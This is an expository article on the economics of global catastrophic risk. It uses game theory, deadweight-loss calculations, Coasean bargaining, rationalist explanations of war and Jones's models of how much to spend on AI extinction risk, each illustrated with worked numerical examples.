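# Economic models of catastrophic risk as coordination failures

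## What counts as a coordination failure over a catastrophe

A global catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that would severely harm people across the world, up to human extinction. Common examples are pandemics, nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence. Economists often model such risks as games, in which several actors each make a choice and the result for each depends on everyone's choices. The models address how governments and firms that each choose sensibly for themselves can leave the risk higher than any of them would like, even though hardly anyone wants a catastrophe. Economists call this a collective action problem, meaning that each actor's best choice leads to a result that all of them like less than one they could reach together. If nobody solves it, the outcome is a coordination failure in the broad sense of the term.

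A coordination failure requires several parties whose choices interact, and an alternative that would be better for all of them. Many disasters don't meet this definition. In *The Economics of Catastrophes*, Zeckhauser (1996) calls an event such as an air crash a "mere catastrophe" if insurance spreads the loss and the people who decided on safety had roughly the right incentives. He treats the early use of asbestos similarly, since a reasonable decision can end badly. An employer who skimps on fire safety because the workers will bear most of the harm is at fault, but this isn't a coordination failure, because the employer gains at the workers' expense.

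When a country pays for laboratories that can detect a new virus early, people abroad become safer too. Their gain is an externality, a cost or benefit of a choice that falls on people other than the one who chooses. A laboratory that leaks a virus creates a harmful externality. Early warning is also a public good, because it benefits everyone, whether or not they paid, and one person's use leaves no less for others. That makes free-riding attractive, which means benefiting from a public good while leaving others to pay for it. A change that helps someone and harms no one is a Pareto improvement. In every coordination failure, people fail to bring about a Pareto improvement, and economists measure the lost benefit as deadweight loss.

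### Three games about spending on safety

In this invented example, changing one assumption turns one kind of problem into another. Two countries face a disaster that would cost each of them 100 billion dollars. If neither does anything, the chance of it this year is 10 per cent, so each expects to lose 10 billion. A safety programme costs a country 4 billion. If both countries run one, the chance falls to 4 per cent and each country's expected cost is 8 billion, made up of 4 billion for the programme and 4 billion in expected losses. The example varies only how far a programme lowers the chance of disaster when just one country runs one. The table gives each country's expected cost in billions of dollars, so lower is better.

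| | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination game | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster with one programme | 7% | 9% | 5% |
| Both spend | 8 each | 8 each | 8 each |
| Only one spends | 11 for the spender, 7 for the other | 13 for the spender, 9 for the other | 9 for the spender, 5 for the other |
| Neither spends | 10 each | 10 each | 10 each |

Theorists predict the outcome by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing only its own. The prisoner's dilemma has just one. If the other country spends, a country faces a bill of 8 billion if it also spends and 7 billion if it holds back. If the other country holds back, the bill is 11 billion if it spends and 10 billion if it doesn't. Holding back saves 1 billion either way, so theorists predict that neither country will spend and each will face a bill of 10 billion, although both would prefer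 8 billion. This happens because of the externality. A programme that costs 4 billion cuts expected losses by 3 billion at home and another 3 billion abroad, so the two countries together gain 2 billion, but the country that pays loses 1 billion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran an experiment with payoffs of this kind in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story about prison sentences to make the idea accessible to psychologists.

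Now suppose that a lone programme achieves little because the danger still gets through on the other side. The chance of disaster falls only to 9 per cent, and each country's best choice depends on what its neighbour does. If the neighbour spends, spending costs 8 and holding back costs 9. If the neighbour holds back, spending costs 13 and holding back costs 10. Both countries spending and both holding back are therefore Nash equilibria, and which one comes about depends on what each country believes the other will do. Let q be the chance that the other country spends. Spending then has an expected cost of 13 − 5q and holding back 10 − q, so spending is cheaper only when q exceeds three quarters. Two countries that each put q at 60 per cent will both hold back, confirming each other's doubts.

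In chicken, one country's programme achieves most of the risk reduction that two would. If its neighbour spends, a country does best to hold back (a loss of 5 against 8), and if its neighbour holds back, it does best to spend (a loss of 9 against 10). In the stable outcomes exactly one country spends, and each wants the other to do it. *Social Dilemmas* gives the example of a busy parent who would like someone else to bring the refreshments for a school party, but would rather bring all of them than see the party fail. The danger is that each side waits for the other. If the countries cannot settle who goes first, there is a further equilibrium in which each spends with a probability of one quarter, and then neither acts nine times out of sixteen.

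Chicken is also a game in which more cooperation can leave the countries worse off overall. Their combined costs are 14 with one programme and 16 with two. A single decision-maker who counted both countries' costs (economists call this the planner's benchmark) would build one programme and might split the cost.

### The two senses, and why the remedies differ

Many economists reserve "coordination failure" for cases in which players settle on one stable outcome when a better one exists (the middle column of the table). In the encyclopedia entry *Coordination Failure*, two players get 1 each if both choose A and 2 each if both choose B, while a player who chooses B alone gets nothing. Both outcomes are stable, and the players fail to coordinate if they settle on A. Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, attributed such failures in whole economies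 to strategic complementarities, in which each actor has reason to do more when others do more. By this strict definition, a prisoner's dilemma is not a coordination failure, because it has no better stable outcome. Writers on catastrophic risk mostly use the term broadly, for any unsolved collective action problem, and it has that meaning here unless it is marked "strict".

The distinction matters because the two problems have different remedies. Amartya Sen (1967), in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, separated them while asking how much a society should save for its future, and named them the isolation paradox and the assurance problem. Hammond (2008) explains both in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*. The isolation paradox is a prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which cooperating is worse for the individual whatever the others do. In the assurance problem, cooperating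 is the best reply once everyone else cooperates, but people lack confidence that the others will.

In a coordination game, information may be enough to secure cooperation. If inspectors can show each country that the other's programme exists, neither wants to back out. Coordination can still be hard with many players. If a country gains from spending only when all twenty of its partners spend, and each partner independently has a 95 per cent chance of spending, all twenty will spend about 36 per cent of the time.

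The same inspectors don't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because a country that is certain its partner will spend still saves 1 billion by holding back. With the numbers above, a penalty of more than 1 billion for holding back would change the payoffs enough to make spending the better choice. Cooperation can also last if the countries play repeatedly and each spends only as long as the other always has. A country that cheats then saves 1 billion once but loses 2 billion in every later year, because its bill is 10 billion instead of 8 billion. Cheating is therefore not worthwhile if a country gives next year's costs at least a third of the weight it gives this year's. Neighbours who expect to deal with each other for decades can easily meet this condition, but it is much harder to meet when a single round might settle everything or leave nobody to play the next.

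Hammond explores a stranger solution, in which people act as though their own cooperation made others more likely to cooperate, without believing that it does. This can sustain cooperation, but only if enough people think that way. He also notes that the best rule may be for only some people to cooperate, as with voting, where one more voter eventually adds too little benefit to justify the trip to the polls.

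### From interest groups to human extinction

Economists applied these ideas to more ordinary problems before applying them to catastrophic risk. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued against the assumption that people with a common interest will act on it. A member of a large group bears the full cost of a contribution and sees almost no difference from it, so large groups provide too little of the shared benefit unless they can compel their members or reward contributors separately. Small groups do better, partly because one member may gain enough from the benefit to be willing to pay for all of it.

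Three years later the ecologist Garrett Hardin described the harmful version in a parable, "The Tragedy of the Commons". A herdsman keeps all the profit from each animal he adds but shares the damage to the pasture with everyone, so the herds grow until the pasture fails. Hardin proposed coercion that people agree to impose on themselves. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later documented communities that had managed shared pastures and fisheries for generations under their own rules, so the outcome in Hardin's parable is not inevitable.

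Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that enemies nearly always share some interest, and that two nuclear powers share a very large one. Each may still be tempted to strike first because it fears the other is about to. His later book *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978) is about groups of people whose separate choices produce a result that none of them wants.

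Zeckhauser took that second book as his starting point for what he called the many-imposer catastrophe. Ten equal landowners or towns lie along a river. Each can do something profitable, such as filling in a marsh for building land, that is worth 1 to itself and makes a flood more likely. A flood costs 100 in all. Because each party bears only a tenth of the loss, it goes ahead as long as its action adds less than ten percentage points to the chance of a flood. For the ten together, an action is worthwhile only if it adds less than one percentage point. Zeckhauser draws a rising risk curve on which six go ahead, although the efficient number is one. The six also end up better off than the four who abstain, so the parties race to be among them. Oddly, a river that became abruptly more dangerous at some threshold could be safer in practice, because the landowners would stop short of it. Zeckhauser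 doubts that this helps much, since people seldom know where the threshold lies in real catastrophes.

In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner argued that the world was neglecting catastrophic risks. *The Big One* (Parson, 2007) recounts that he attributed this neglect partly to causes other than incentives: psychological, cultural and social factors that make such risks hard to think about. Posner singled out asteroid impacts, a runaway accident in a particle accelerator, climate change and bioterrorism. He set aside natural pandemics as too small and superintelligent machines as decades away.

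Posner compared annual spending on asteroids, about 4 million dollars, with the expected loss from a two-kilometre asteroid. Such an asteroid would kill 1.5 billion people and has about a 1 in 250,000 chance of striking each year. Posner valued each life at 2 million dollars, which makes the expected loss 12 billion dollars a year. Parson objects that this comparison cannot determine the right budget, which depends on how much an extra dollar lowers the risk. He agrees that the world should do more about asteroids, and he, rather than Posner, points out that paying for a global public good is politically difficult. The gap between spending and expected loss is equally consistent with free-riding and with inattention.

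In 2013, the philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the public-good argument to existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. He described reducing these risks as a global public good. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed, concluded that individual nations will therefore tend to underinvest in reducing them.

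### The missing market for survival

Andrew Leigh, an economist and member of the Australian government, brought these strands together in *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), a lecture he gave at the University of Tasmania in May 2026. In its small formal model, the chance of extinction rises with A, the stock of dangerous capability, and falls with D, the capacity for defence. Mitigation can slow the growth of A or add to D. Leigh claims that one more unit of mitigation is worth more to society than to whoever pays for it, and he gives several reasons for this gap under the heading "the missing market for survival".

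Future generations have the most at stake, but they do not exist yet, so they cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue. Leigh acknowledges that this argument has force only for those who give moral weight to lives that have not begun. How much weight they should give is part of the separate question of how to value extinction. The neglect of future people is an externality, but it is not a game in the economic sense, because future people cannot act. Today's countries could cooperate perfectly with one another and still neglect them.

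The familiar problem is free-riding between countries. When one government pays for safer laboratories or stronger controls on AI, the risk falls for every country, so each government has reason to hope that another will pay. Leigh's description fits the prisoner's dilemma best. Whether a given danger is a prisoner's dilemma depends on what one country can achieve by acting alone (see the table), which the lecture does not discuss.

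Leigh's third cause concerns innovation. Capability brings a firm profit and a state strategic advantage, whereas much of the benefit of defence goes to rivals and later generations. Investment therefore tilts towards capability; he says people are "better at inventing the rifle than the gun safe". The reasoning is sound, but Leigh doesn't measure the tilt, and markets do pay for some kinds of defence, such as vaccines. His historical cases also fit the theory only loosely. Easter Island and Norse Greenland, which he takes from Jared Diamond's *Collapse*, illustrate societies adapting too slowly to a danger at home more than countries waiting for one another to act.

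Leigh adds two problems that would remain even under a single world government. Nobody has a long record from which to estimate the chance of extinction, so officials may underestimate it. Politicians also get little credit for preventing a disaster, because voters never see the disaster that was avoided. Voters have little reason to study a global danger, since one person's vote hardly affects it, so they free-ride by leaving that work to others.

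## Deadweight loss as a measure of what failed coordination costs

Deadweight loss is the net benefit that the planner's benchmark would deliver but nobody receives in the actual outcome. Textbooks usually introduce it with a tax on an ordinary market. In an invented example, buyers value the first unit of a good at about 100 dollars and each further unit at 1 dollar less. The first unit costs sellers almost nothing to make, and each further unit costs 1 dollar more. The value of one more unit is its marginal benefit, and the cost of making it is its marginal cost. Both equal 50 dollars at the fiftieth unit, so the efficient quantity is 50 units.

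A tax of 20 dollars a unit reduces trade from 50 units to 40. At 40 units, buyers value another unit at 60 dollars and sellers can make it for 40. The gains from trading the ten lost units start at 20 dollars and fall to zero, and their total is the deadweight loss. On a graph, it is the triangle between the marginal benefit and marginal cost lines, with an area of ½ × 10 × 20 = 100 dollars. The government also collects 800 dollars in tax, but this is a transfer from buyers and sellers. Doubling the tax quadruples the deadweight loss, because the triangle's base and height both double.

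Even without a tax, countries provide too little safety from a shared catastrophe, because the externality leads each one to stop too early. To measure the shortfall, economists need to know the efficient amount of a public good. The economist Paul Samuelson gave the rule for this in a 1954 paper that was only two and a half pages long, according to *Fifty Years after Samuelson's “The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure”* (Pickhardt, 2009). Samuelson traced the underlying theory to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers of the previous 75 years.

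Everyone benefits at once from the same unit of a public good, so its value is the sum of their benefits, whereas an apple is worth only what it is worth to the person who eats it. Samuelson's condition is therefore that the optimal amount of a public good is where marginal cost equals the sum of everyone's marginal benefits. If a laboratory that detects new viruses would cost 6 billion dollars and be worth 1 billion to each of ten countries, building it would produce a net benefit of 4 billion, but no country would build it alone because it would spend 6 billion to gain 1 billion.

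### Ten countries, acting separately and together

No standard paper seems to work out the deadweight loss from a catastrophic risk at length. Modellers usually only compare the actual outcome with the planner's choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for instance, compares the decisions of rivals racing to deploy advanced AI with the threshold at which a planner would deploy it. The derivation below applies the textbook measure to a constructed example of a shared risk, with invented numbers.

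N identical countries would each lose L in a catastrophe. Each country chooses an amount of safety effort, x, at a cost of cx²/2. The next unit of effort costs cx, which rises with x because countries take the cheapest measures first. Each unit of effort in any country lowers the probability of the catastrophe by k for all of them.

A country deciding for itself gains kL from each unit of effort, because its own expected damage falls by that amount. It adds effort until the next unit costs kL, so cx = kL and x = kL/c. This choice is best whatever the other countries do, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma with many players, and a coordination failure only in the broad sense. A planner counts a gain of kL in each of the N countries, as Samuelson's condition requires, and sets cx = NkL. Each country's effort is then x = NkL/c, which is N times what it would choose for itself.

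The deadweight loss is again a triangle. The first unit that a country leaves out would have cost kL and brought the world NkL, a net gain of (N−1)kL. That gain shrinks to zero over the (N−1)kL/c units that separate the country's choice from the planner's. Half the base times the height gives (N−1)²(kL)²/(2c) for one country. For all of them together:

Deadweight loss = N(N−1)²(kL)²/(2c)

The same method, starting from zero effort, gives the whole surplus that the countries could attain, N³(kL)²/(2c), where surplus means the expected damage avoided minus the cost of avoiding it. Dividing the deadweight loss by this surplus gives (1−1/N)², so the share lost depends only on the number of countries. Two countries lose a quarter of the surplus, ten lose 81 per cent and a hundred lose 98 per cent.

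Suppose N is 10, each country would lose 10 trillion dollars in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe starts at 2 per cent. One unit of effort lowers that chance by 0.01 percentage points, and c is 1 billion dollars. Each unit is then worth 1 billion dollars to each country and 10 billion to all ten together. The table gives totals for the ten countries, with money in billions of dollars.

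| | Separate action | Joint action |
|---|---|---|
| Effort by each country | 1 unit | 10 units |
| Chance of catastrophe | 1.9% | 1% |
| Expected damage avoided | 100 | 1,000 |
| Cost of effort | 5 | 500 |
| Surplus | 95 | 500 |
| Expected damage remaining | 1,900 | 1,000 |

The deadweight loss is 500 − 95 = 405 billion dollars, much less than the 1.9 trillion of expected damage that remains when the countries act separately. Joint action would still leave 1 trillion of that damage, because removing more of the risk would cost more than it is worth. It would prevent the other 900 billion at an extra cost of 495 billion, for a net gain of 405 billion. Treating all the remaining damage as the cost of failed coordination would therefore overstate that cost more than fourfold. Parson made a similar objection to Posner's asteroid figures.

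Zeckhauser likewise counts the cost of a catastrophe as the losses plus whatever people spend to reduce them. He illustrates this with hypothetical figures for cleaning up toxic waste sites in the United States. Doing nothing results in 80 billion dollars of damage. A 100 billion clean-up reduces the damage to 20 billion, for a total cost of 120 billion, while a well-chosen 30 billion clean-up leaves 30 billion of damage, for a total of 60 billion. Compared with that best option, doing nothing wastes 20 billion and the 100 billion clean-up wastes 60 billion, so deadweight loss can come from too much safety as well as too little.

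Zeckhauser's river example is the closest published parallel to the ten-country example. Six landowners build, although the efficient number is one. Zeckhauser does not report the deadweight loss, but his assumptions imply a range. Each of the five extra projects is worth 1 to its owner and adds between 1 and 10 to expected flood damage, so the total loss is between 0 and 45, on a scale where a flood causes damage of 100.

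The deadweight loss grows with the square of L, the damage from a catastrophe, so halving L would reduce the estimate from 405 billion to about 101 billion. Doubling L would lead the planner to eliminate the risk altogether, and the formula does not apply to larger values of L because a probability cannot fall below zero. The share of the surplus wasted, 81 per cent, depends on how fast the cost of effort rises. If that cost were cx³/3 instead of cx²/2, extra safety would become expensive sooner, joint action would reduce the risk only to about 1.7 per cent, and the countries would waste 54 per cent of the surplus.

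Computer scientists measure the same failure as a ratio, the price of anarchy. *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game* (2013) defines it as the total cost in the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the total cost at the optimum. The ten countries bear 1,905 billion in damage and effort when they act separately and 1,500 billion when they act jointly, a ratio of 1.27. If the starting risk were 12 per cent and nothing else changed, the ratio would fall to about 1.04, although the countries would still waste 405 billion. The ratio looks small when most of the damage is too expensive for anyone to prevent.

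Other writers use the ratio of benefits instead, as *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) does for a standard public goods game. In this game, contributions grow by some factor before the players share them equally. The ratio equals that factor, so if contributions triple, free-riders end up with a third of what they could have had. A high price of anarchy does not prove that people are selfish. In a pandemic model, *Individual Altruism Cannot Overcome Congestion Effects in a Global Pandemic Game* (2021) finds that the ratio has an upper limit when the population is selfish but not when it is altruistic.

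### Why the countries do not simply make a deal

If the ten countries could agree on joint action, each would be 40.5 billion dollars better off. An explanation of the deadweight loss therefore has to include a reason why they forgo this gain.

*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) uses the example of a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbouring farmer's land to show what bargaining could achieve if it cost nothing. A third steer would destroy another 3 dollars' worth of crops. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, he keeps the third steer only if it is worth more than 3 dollars to him. If the law lets the cattle roam, the farmer would pay up to 3 dollars to be rid of the steer, and the rancher gives up that payment by keeping it. The steer costs him 3 dollars either way, so the herd is the same size under both laws, and the law affects only how much money each man ends up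 with.

Coase also objected to treating one side as the culprit. Stopping the harm to the farmer would harm the rancher, and he thought the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm. Sometimes it is cheaper for the victim to move. If cattle do 3 dollars of damage a year to a field that earns the farmer only 2 dollars, and the rancher has to pay for that damage, both gain if the rancher instead pays the farmer between 2 and 3 dollars a year to leave the field empty.

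Economists later turned this into the Coase theorem. Medema (2014), in *Juris Prudence*, gives a typical version, which says that if property rights are well defined and transactions cost nothing, the parties will bargain to an efficient result, and the result will be the same whoever holds the rights at the start. He adds that Coase regarded the attention given to the theorem as a misunderstanding. Coase had called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption" because people have to find out whom to deal with, tell them the terms, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the others keep to it. They will make the deal only if they gain more from it than these steps cost.

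Transaction costs explain little about why ten governments fail to coordinate, since paying diplomats, lawyers and inspectors would hardly use up a gain of 405 billion dollars. These costs matter far more when the parties are numerous or keep changing. Zeckhauser notes that a firm trucking chemicals would have to negotiate with everyone along the route. If an oil company paid a thousand fishermen to stay out of a tanker lane, another thousand could take their place. A government that paid laboratories to give up dangerous experiments could have the same problem if new laboratories took them up.

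Medema describes two further obstacles that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi raised in the 1960s, the cost of bringing people together to negotiate and free-riding. Free-riding is a serious obstacle even for the ten countries. If nine of them make the best agreement they can among themselves and the tenth stays out, the nine each supply 9 units of effort and the tenth supplies only the 1 unit that is best for it alone. The outsider then gains 81.5 billion dollars net, compared with 50 billion if it had joined, so every country wants the others to reach an agreement while it stays out. The nine get 41.5 billion each, still far more than the 9.5 billion they would get with no agreement.

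Some of the people affected have no say in the outcome. When fishermen sued the oil company Exxon over the 1989 tanker spill in Alaska, Zeckhauser notes, nobody represented the people in San Francisco who would pay more for oil if the courts made shippers too cautious. Future generations are also unrepresented, so a deal can satisfy everyone who negotiated it and still be inefficient once the planner counts the people left out.

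### Wars that leave both sides worse off

War raises the same puzzle with few parties, all of them present. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two states dividing 100 dollars. Either can fight, which costs each side 20 dollars and gives each an even chance of taking everything. Fighting is therefore worth 30 dollars to each (half of 100, minus 20), so both do better with any peaceful split from 31–69 to 69–31. A war would destroy 40 of the 100 dollars, which is its deadweight loss. More generally, if state A would win with probability p, and war costs A a share cA of the prize and B a share cB, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − cA and p + cB.

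This result undermines several familiar explanations of war. Neither the lack of a world government to prevent wars nor each side's expectation of gaining from fighting explains why the two sides missed a settlement that was better for both. Fearon finds two convincing answers. One is that states have private information and reason to misrepresent it, and the other is that they cannot commit themselves to keeping a bargain.

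If both states in the example are certain of victory, each values war at 80 dollars and no split of 100 can satisfy both. They could correct the mistake by sharing what they know, but each also wants a good bargain and may gain by bluffing. Early in 1904, Japan's chief of staff put the chance of beating Russia at fifty-fifty, while Russian leaders felt almost certain of winning. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but the Russians had no reason to believe its boasts, and explaining its plan of attack would have made the plan less likely to work. In July 1914, German leaders heard from St Petersburg that Russia would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but they discounted the warning because Russia would have said the same if it were bluffing.

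States can make a threat credible by doing something costly, such as mobilising troops, but this may bring war closer. In *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) conclude that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the two sides have different information about the balance of power.

With public goods, by contrast, Samuelson observed that each person has a selfish reason to understate how much he values a shared benefit, in the hope of paying less for it. If the ten countries agreed to share the cost of safety according to what each stood to lose, each would have reason to understate its losses, and they would agree on too little effort.

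Fearon illustrates the second answer with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise, and repeated dealings don't help if the first betrayal is fatal. States are in a similar position when attacking first brings a large enough advantage. Suppose the state that strikes first in the 100-dollar dispute wins three times out of four. A surprise attack is then worth 75 − 20 = 55 dollars, so each state needs at least 55 to stay peaceful, but there are only 100 to share. Both states would still prefer many possible divisions to war, but neither could trust the other to respect them.

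Fearon doubts that this extreme case is common. Even in 1914, he notes, leaders did not think that one side would always want to attack no matter how they settled their disputes. He thinks first-strike advantages are more likely to reduce the number of workable settlements and make other difficulties harder to overcome. He gives more weight to preventive war, in which a declining state attacks because its rising rival cannot promise to go easy on it later. The declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept once the rival is stronger, even if it does not expect an invasion. Powell (2006) finds a common source for these problems in large, rapid shifts of power.

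Powell also disputes a third possible answer, that some prizes cannot be divided, which Fearon thought logically sound but less convincing. Powell argues that even when a prize is indivisible, there are bargains both sides prefer to war. Rivals for a throne could hold a lottery, for example, and Fearon mentions that Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

The ten countries also have a commitment problem. If nine keep to the joint plan and the tenth returns to a single unit of effort, the tenth saves 49.5 billion dollars in costs and bears 9 billion more in expected damage. Its net gain is 40.5 billion, on top of the equal amount it gained from the agreement. Fearon considers a coordination game between two states easy to solve compared with a commitment problem. If he is right, lasting waste between a few well-informed powers is more likely to come from bargains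 they cannot trust each other to keep than from a failure to coordinate.

Fearon treats each state as a single rational actor. He deliberately leaves out leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs, although he considers such cases very important. Such leaders may not want a settlement that would benefit both countries.

### Where the measure can mislead

The ten-country example is easy to interpret because the countries are identical, so joint action benefits them all equally. Suppose instead that one country would lose 5 trillion dollars in a catastrophe, half as much as each of the others. The planner would ask every country for 9.5 units of effort, at a cost of about 45.1 billion each. The country with less at stake would avoid 47.5 billion in expected damage, for a net gain of about 2.4 billion. Under separate action it gains 4.6 billion, because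 it spends very little and benefits from the others' effort. The efficient plan therefore leaves this country worse off, even though the deadweight loss from separate action is still about 366 billion dollars.

The tenth would agree if paid slightly more than 2.25 billion, which the other nine could easily afford. Joint action would then be a Pareto improvement rather than a gain for the nine at the tenth's expense. Economists often count a change as efficient if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Deadweight loss relies on this standard, called the Kaldor–Hicks test, so a positive deadweight loss does not by itself show that a change would benefit everyone.

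Adding up money also gives more weight to people who have more of it. Economists usually value safety by willingness to pay, the most a person or country would give up for a given reduction in risk. Suppose a 5 billion dollar programme would save the same number of lives in each of two equally populous countries. The people of one would pay 10 billion for it, and the people of the other, who have a tenth of the income, would pay 1 billion. Failing to run the programme then counts as a deadweight loss in the rich country but not in the poor one. A planner could correct for this by treating a dollar as worth ten times as much to people with a tenth of the income, but that is a moral judgement that market data cannot settle.

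Zeckhauser raises the same difficulty when he discusses the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, which killed about 2,000 people by his figures. The American company Union Carbide paid 470 million dollars for it. He asks whether, from an Indian point of view, an American firm should pay as much for an Indian life as for an American one. Measuring deadweight loss requires having already decided how a planner should value lives, including those of future people.

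The calculation also assumes that everyone agrees on the size of the danger. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), an AI race is inefficient for all its participants only if the catastrophic risk is large enough to outweigh even the gains from winning, and the competitors take that risk into account. The paper calls the second condition "more tenuous". Without it, duplicated research and bidding wars for staff would still be inefficient, but the stakes would be lower. In the ten-country example, a government that believed k to be zero would see no surplus to bargain over.

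Zeckhauser observes that insurance and liability, the usual ways of dealing with catastrophes, would have been useless in a nuclear war. Dead victims cannot be compensated, and after human extinction nobody would be left to pay either. People could in principle accept payment beforehand for running a risk, but the value of L would then depend on how they were asked about it. The amount people would pay to escape certain death is limited by what they own, whereas many would refuse any sum to undergo it. Because deadweight loss rises with the square of L, the choice between these two questions can affect the result more than everything else in the calculation.

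The probabilities may be just as hard to estimate, and Leigh acknowledges in the Australian Treasury lecture that economists' standard tools work best for small changes and for risks that markets can price. He would still keep cost–benefit analysis because it gives economists a disciplined way to assess the scale of the loss.

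## How much risk a single decision-maker would accept

To estimate a deadweight loss, economists must first work out what a planner would choose. The ten-country example used given values for the damage and the effectiveness of safety effort. Economists who study real dangers have to supply those values themselves, and they usually model one decision-maker with no rivals. Their answers range from spending nothing to giving up almost all consumption, and much of that range comes from different assumptions about how people value money and survival.

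### Pricing a small chance of death

Many of these calculations begin with the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay 1,000 dollars to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay 10 million dollars to save one life on average. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that American agencies infer such figures mainly from the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to ask people directly.

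In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applies the method to AI. If a life is valued at 10 million dollars, a person would pay 1 per cent of that, or 100,000 dollars, to remove a 1 per cent risk of dying. That is more than a year of American GDP per person, which is about 85,000 dollars, but it protects perhaps 40 years of remaining life. Spread over the 10 to 20 years in which the danger might arise, the payment comes to roughly 5 to 10 per cent of income a year. Jones notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3 per cent, though he concedes that there is little reason to think 4 per cent was the right amount.

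The 100,000 dollars is the price of complete safety, which may not be for sale. In Jones's main case, half of the 1 per cent risk would remain however much people spent. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest, and society has ten years in which to spend. A 40-year-old will have 30 years left by then instead of 40, so Jones lowers the value of a life to 7.5 million dollars. After discounting, that equals about 120 years of consumption, which makes the removable half of the risk worth 0.5 per cent of 120, or 0.6 of a year's GDP. The best share of GDP to spend each year is then roughly:

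Share ≈ value of the removable risk − 1/(effectiveness × years)

With these numbers, the approximate share of GDP is 0.6 − 1/(0.5 × 10), or 40 per cent. The approximation works only for small shares. The exact answer is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years, and spending that much lowers the extinction risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. If the risk starts at 0.5 per cent, the exact answer is 8.3 per cent of GDP.

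Jones then drew his assumptions at random 10 million times, with the initial risk anywhere from zero to 2 per cent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent.

Spending nothing is best when effectiveness × years × the value of the removable risk is less than 1, because even the first dollar spent on safety would then be worth more as ordinary consumption. In the main case the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. It falls to 0.6 if people can remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, or if a year's GDP would eliminate only a tenth of the removable part. It falls to 0.3 if the initial risk is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

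These results put no value on future generations. Counting one more generation, as numerous as the present one, raises optimal spending in the main case from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent. The weakest input is the effectiveness of spending. Economists have decades of evidence on what people pay to avoid small risks, but Jones had to assume how much extinction risk a year's GDP would remove. The share of runs with no spending, 33 per cent, depends on the ranges he chose, so it is not the probability that spending nothing is right.

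### Trading growth for extinction risk

Jones's spending model assumes that people will develop advanced AI. His earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023, a draft of an article published in 2024), asks whether they should use it at all. Jones supposes that AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of human extinction in each year of use. A year of life in the United States is worth about 250,000 dollars, or six times what an average person consumes in a year, so a 1 per cent chance of losing it is equivalent to losing 6 per cent of a year's consumption. This is less than the 10 per cent gain, so the planner uses AI.

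As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, and the planner stops using the AI once it is worth ten. The timing depends on the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as consumption rises. With logarithmic utility (a curvature of 1), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. The planner then stops only after 40 years, when consumption is 55 times higher and the accumulated chance of extinction is one in three. With a curvature of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being has a ceiling. The planner stops after four and a half years, having accepted a 4 per cent risk of extinction for a 57 per cent rise in consumption. If the risk of extinction is 2 per cent a year, the cost starts at 12 per cent of consumption and the planner never uses the AI, even with logarithmic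 utility.

In a second version, society faces the extinction risk only once, when it adopts the AI. The table shows the largest risk the planner would accept. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year.

| Curvature of utility | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
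| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

At a curvature of 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies little risk, because there is a limit to how much value consumption can add in any one year, and people are already close to it. But halving the death rate doubles life expectancy to 200 years, and that limit does not apply to the value of the extra years.

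Giving the future more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk shrinks towards zero, because extinction would forfeit an enormous future. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90 per cent. Jones illustrates the second case with a world that lasts 10,000 years and has a million births a year. Halving the death rate would raise its population from 100 million to 200 million, so a planner who counted every year of life equally would accept almost an even chance of extinction. Many people would not. Jones also notes that his planner considers the certain death of a tenth of humanity as bad as a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies, although many people consider the second worse.

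Even without rivalry, countries might disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Poor people gain more from growth and would accept more risk for it than rich people with the same preferences. Jones told SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, that the entrepreneurs who design AI may also tolerate more risk than the average person.

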